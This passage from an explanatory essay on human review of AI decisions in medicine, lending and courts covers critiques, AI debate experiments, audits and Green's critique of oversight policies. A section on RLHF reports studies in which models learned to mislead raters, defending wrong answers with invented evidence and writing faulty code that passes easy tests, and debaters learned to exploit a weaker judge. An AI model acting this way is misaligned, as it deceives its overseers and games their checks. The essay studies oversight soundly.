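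Formal proofs will probably help less with diagnoses and loans. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that biology has nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees. A bank might prove that its scoring program never reads an applicant's nationality, but the proof would hold even if the program inferred nationality from the postcode. A reviewer who knows how lending discrimination works could spot that gap without understanding the proof.

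### Critiques and debates

A second model can also help a reviewer by looking for errors in the first model's answer. Its critique is most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check, such as a payment date on page 12 that differs from the one in the answer. If a critique like this is wrong, checking it wastes only about a minute.

Reviews of scientific papers provide some limited evidence. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites a field experiment at a machine learning conference in which AI feedback made reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act on, but more specific comments aren't necessarily more accurate. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on manuscripts and concluded that they may be useful for generating comments under human oversight, but not for scoring papers, screening them or checking figures. A model used as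 a critic may also make the same mistake it is supposed to find, a risk that also applies to ratings from other models.

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is hard to defend against an equally capable opponent. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

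Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The table shows how often people were right before and after hearing the arguments.

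| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate seems to protect people from a persuasive adviser who is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when a single adviser argued against a correct first answer, only 49.3% of people kept it. Carro and colleagues' comparison of debate with a single adviser is weaker evidence, because the two groups started from different levels and the nine-point gap between them at the end could be due to chance.

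Debate would still be a poor way to settle every case. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and debates lead the reviewer to the right answer 70% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer would fix 35 of the model's 50 errors but introduce 285 new ones. A hospital or bank might do better to use debates only for cases that already look doubtful, or to treat the losing side's arguments as a list of things to check.

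Whether debate helps also depends on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues describe earlier research in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model isn't reliable either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Groups of people improved more, at least when the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

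### Models trained to win approval

A reviewer's job gets harder if developers train the model to produce answers that reviewers approve of. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. If the raters can't tell which answers are correct, the model may learn to give answers that convince them rather than correct ones.

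Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that training could make a model's wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. They trained small language models on reading questions and programming problems, then gave people three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. With one set of ratings, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers to reading questions before training and 65.1% afterwards. With another, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

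The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. (For programming, the researchers didn't use human ratings in training, but rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for what evaluators checked.)

The experiment used models that were tiny by current standards and evaluators who were in a hurry, so its percentages are weak evidence about today's products. But the incentive to exploit a judge's weaknesses remains. In a 2026 study summarised by Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another 2026 study, by Kenton and colleagues, found that training through debate led to less exploitation of the reward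 than standard training on AI feedback did.

These results suggest that an opponent can reduce the problem without removing it. They don't show whether human reviewers would catch more of the resulting errors, because Wells's judge was a model and Kenton's comparison was with AI feedback.

If a bank lets its supplier train a model on which recommendations loan officers accept, the model will learn to repeat any error the officers miss. The bank should allow training only on answers that someone has verified independently, and test its officers on the new model's errors after each round of training.

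### Whether people should review every case

As models become more capable, organisations could keep a human veto on every case. A person may know something that nobody gave the model, or notice a failure that its developers didn't foresee. The main objection is that people may use the veto badly. By the break-even rule, someone reviewing a model that is rarely wrong needs a very low false-alarm rate, which a reviewer who can't do the task is unlikely to achieve by instinct. Requiring a checkable reason for each override, such as a quotation that doesn't support the claim, could reduce the harm, but it would also block some good objections that are hard to put into words.

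An organisation could instead limit review to cases where people add information. This would save a lot of effort, since Xu and colleagues' participants could have corrected the model on fewer than one question in ten. But their experiment shows how hard it is to find those questions. If a hospital sends its doctors only the cases where the model has low confidence, they will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A bank may have more success if it chooses cases where the model lacks information, for example by sending an officer every application that comes with a document the model can't read. Either organisation should also have people review a random sample of the remaining cases, to find out what its selection misses.

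A third option is to replace case-by-case review with audits and testing. The policy scholar Ben Green's influential paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using one at all, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval. The agency could still use case-by-case review if it had evidence that the review works.

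The best reason for audits is that they can evaluate a model even when nobody can check its individual answers. A loan officer can't know whether one borrower will default, but anyone can count how many of the borrowers a model rated as safe five years ago have since defaulted. Auditors can also take more time over each case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments, with three people reading each file independently. They found that the court's own review had let through defects serious enough to have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases.

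But an audit usually comes too late to help the people in the cases it examines, such as someone who has already lost part of their wages because of an invalid judgment. A right to appeal to a person would protect some of them, since they could point out the error. It would do little for people who never come forward, and in Los Angeles defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases.
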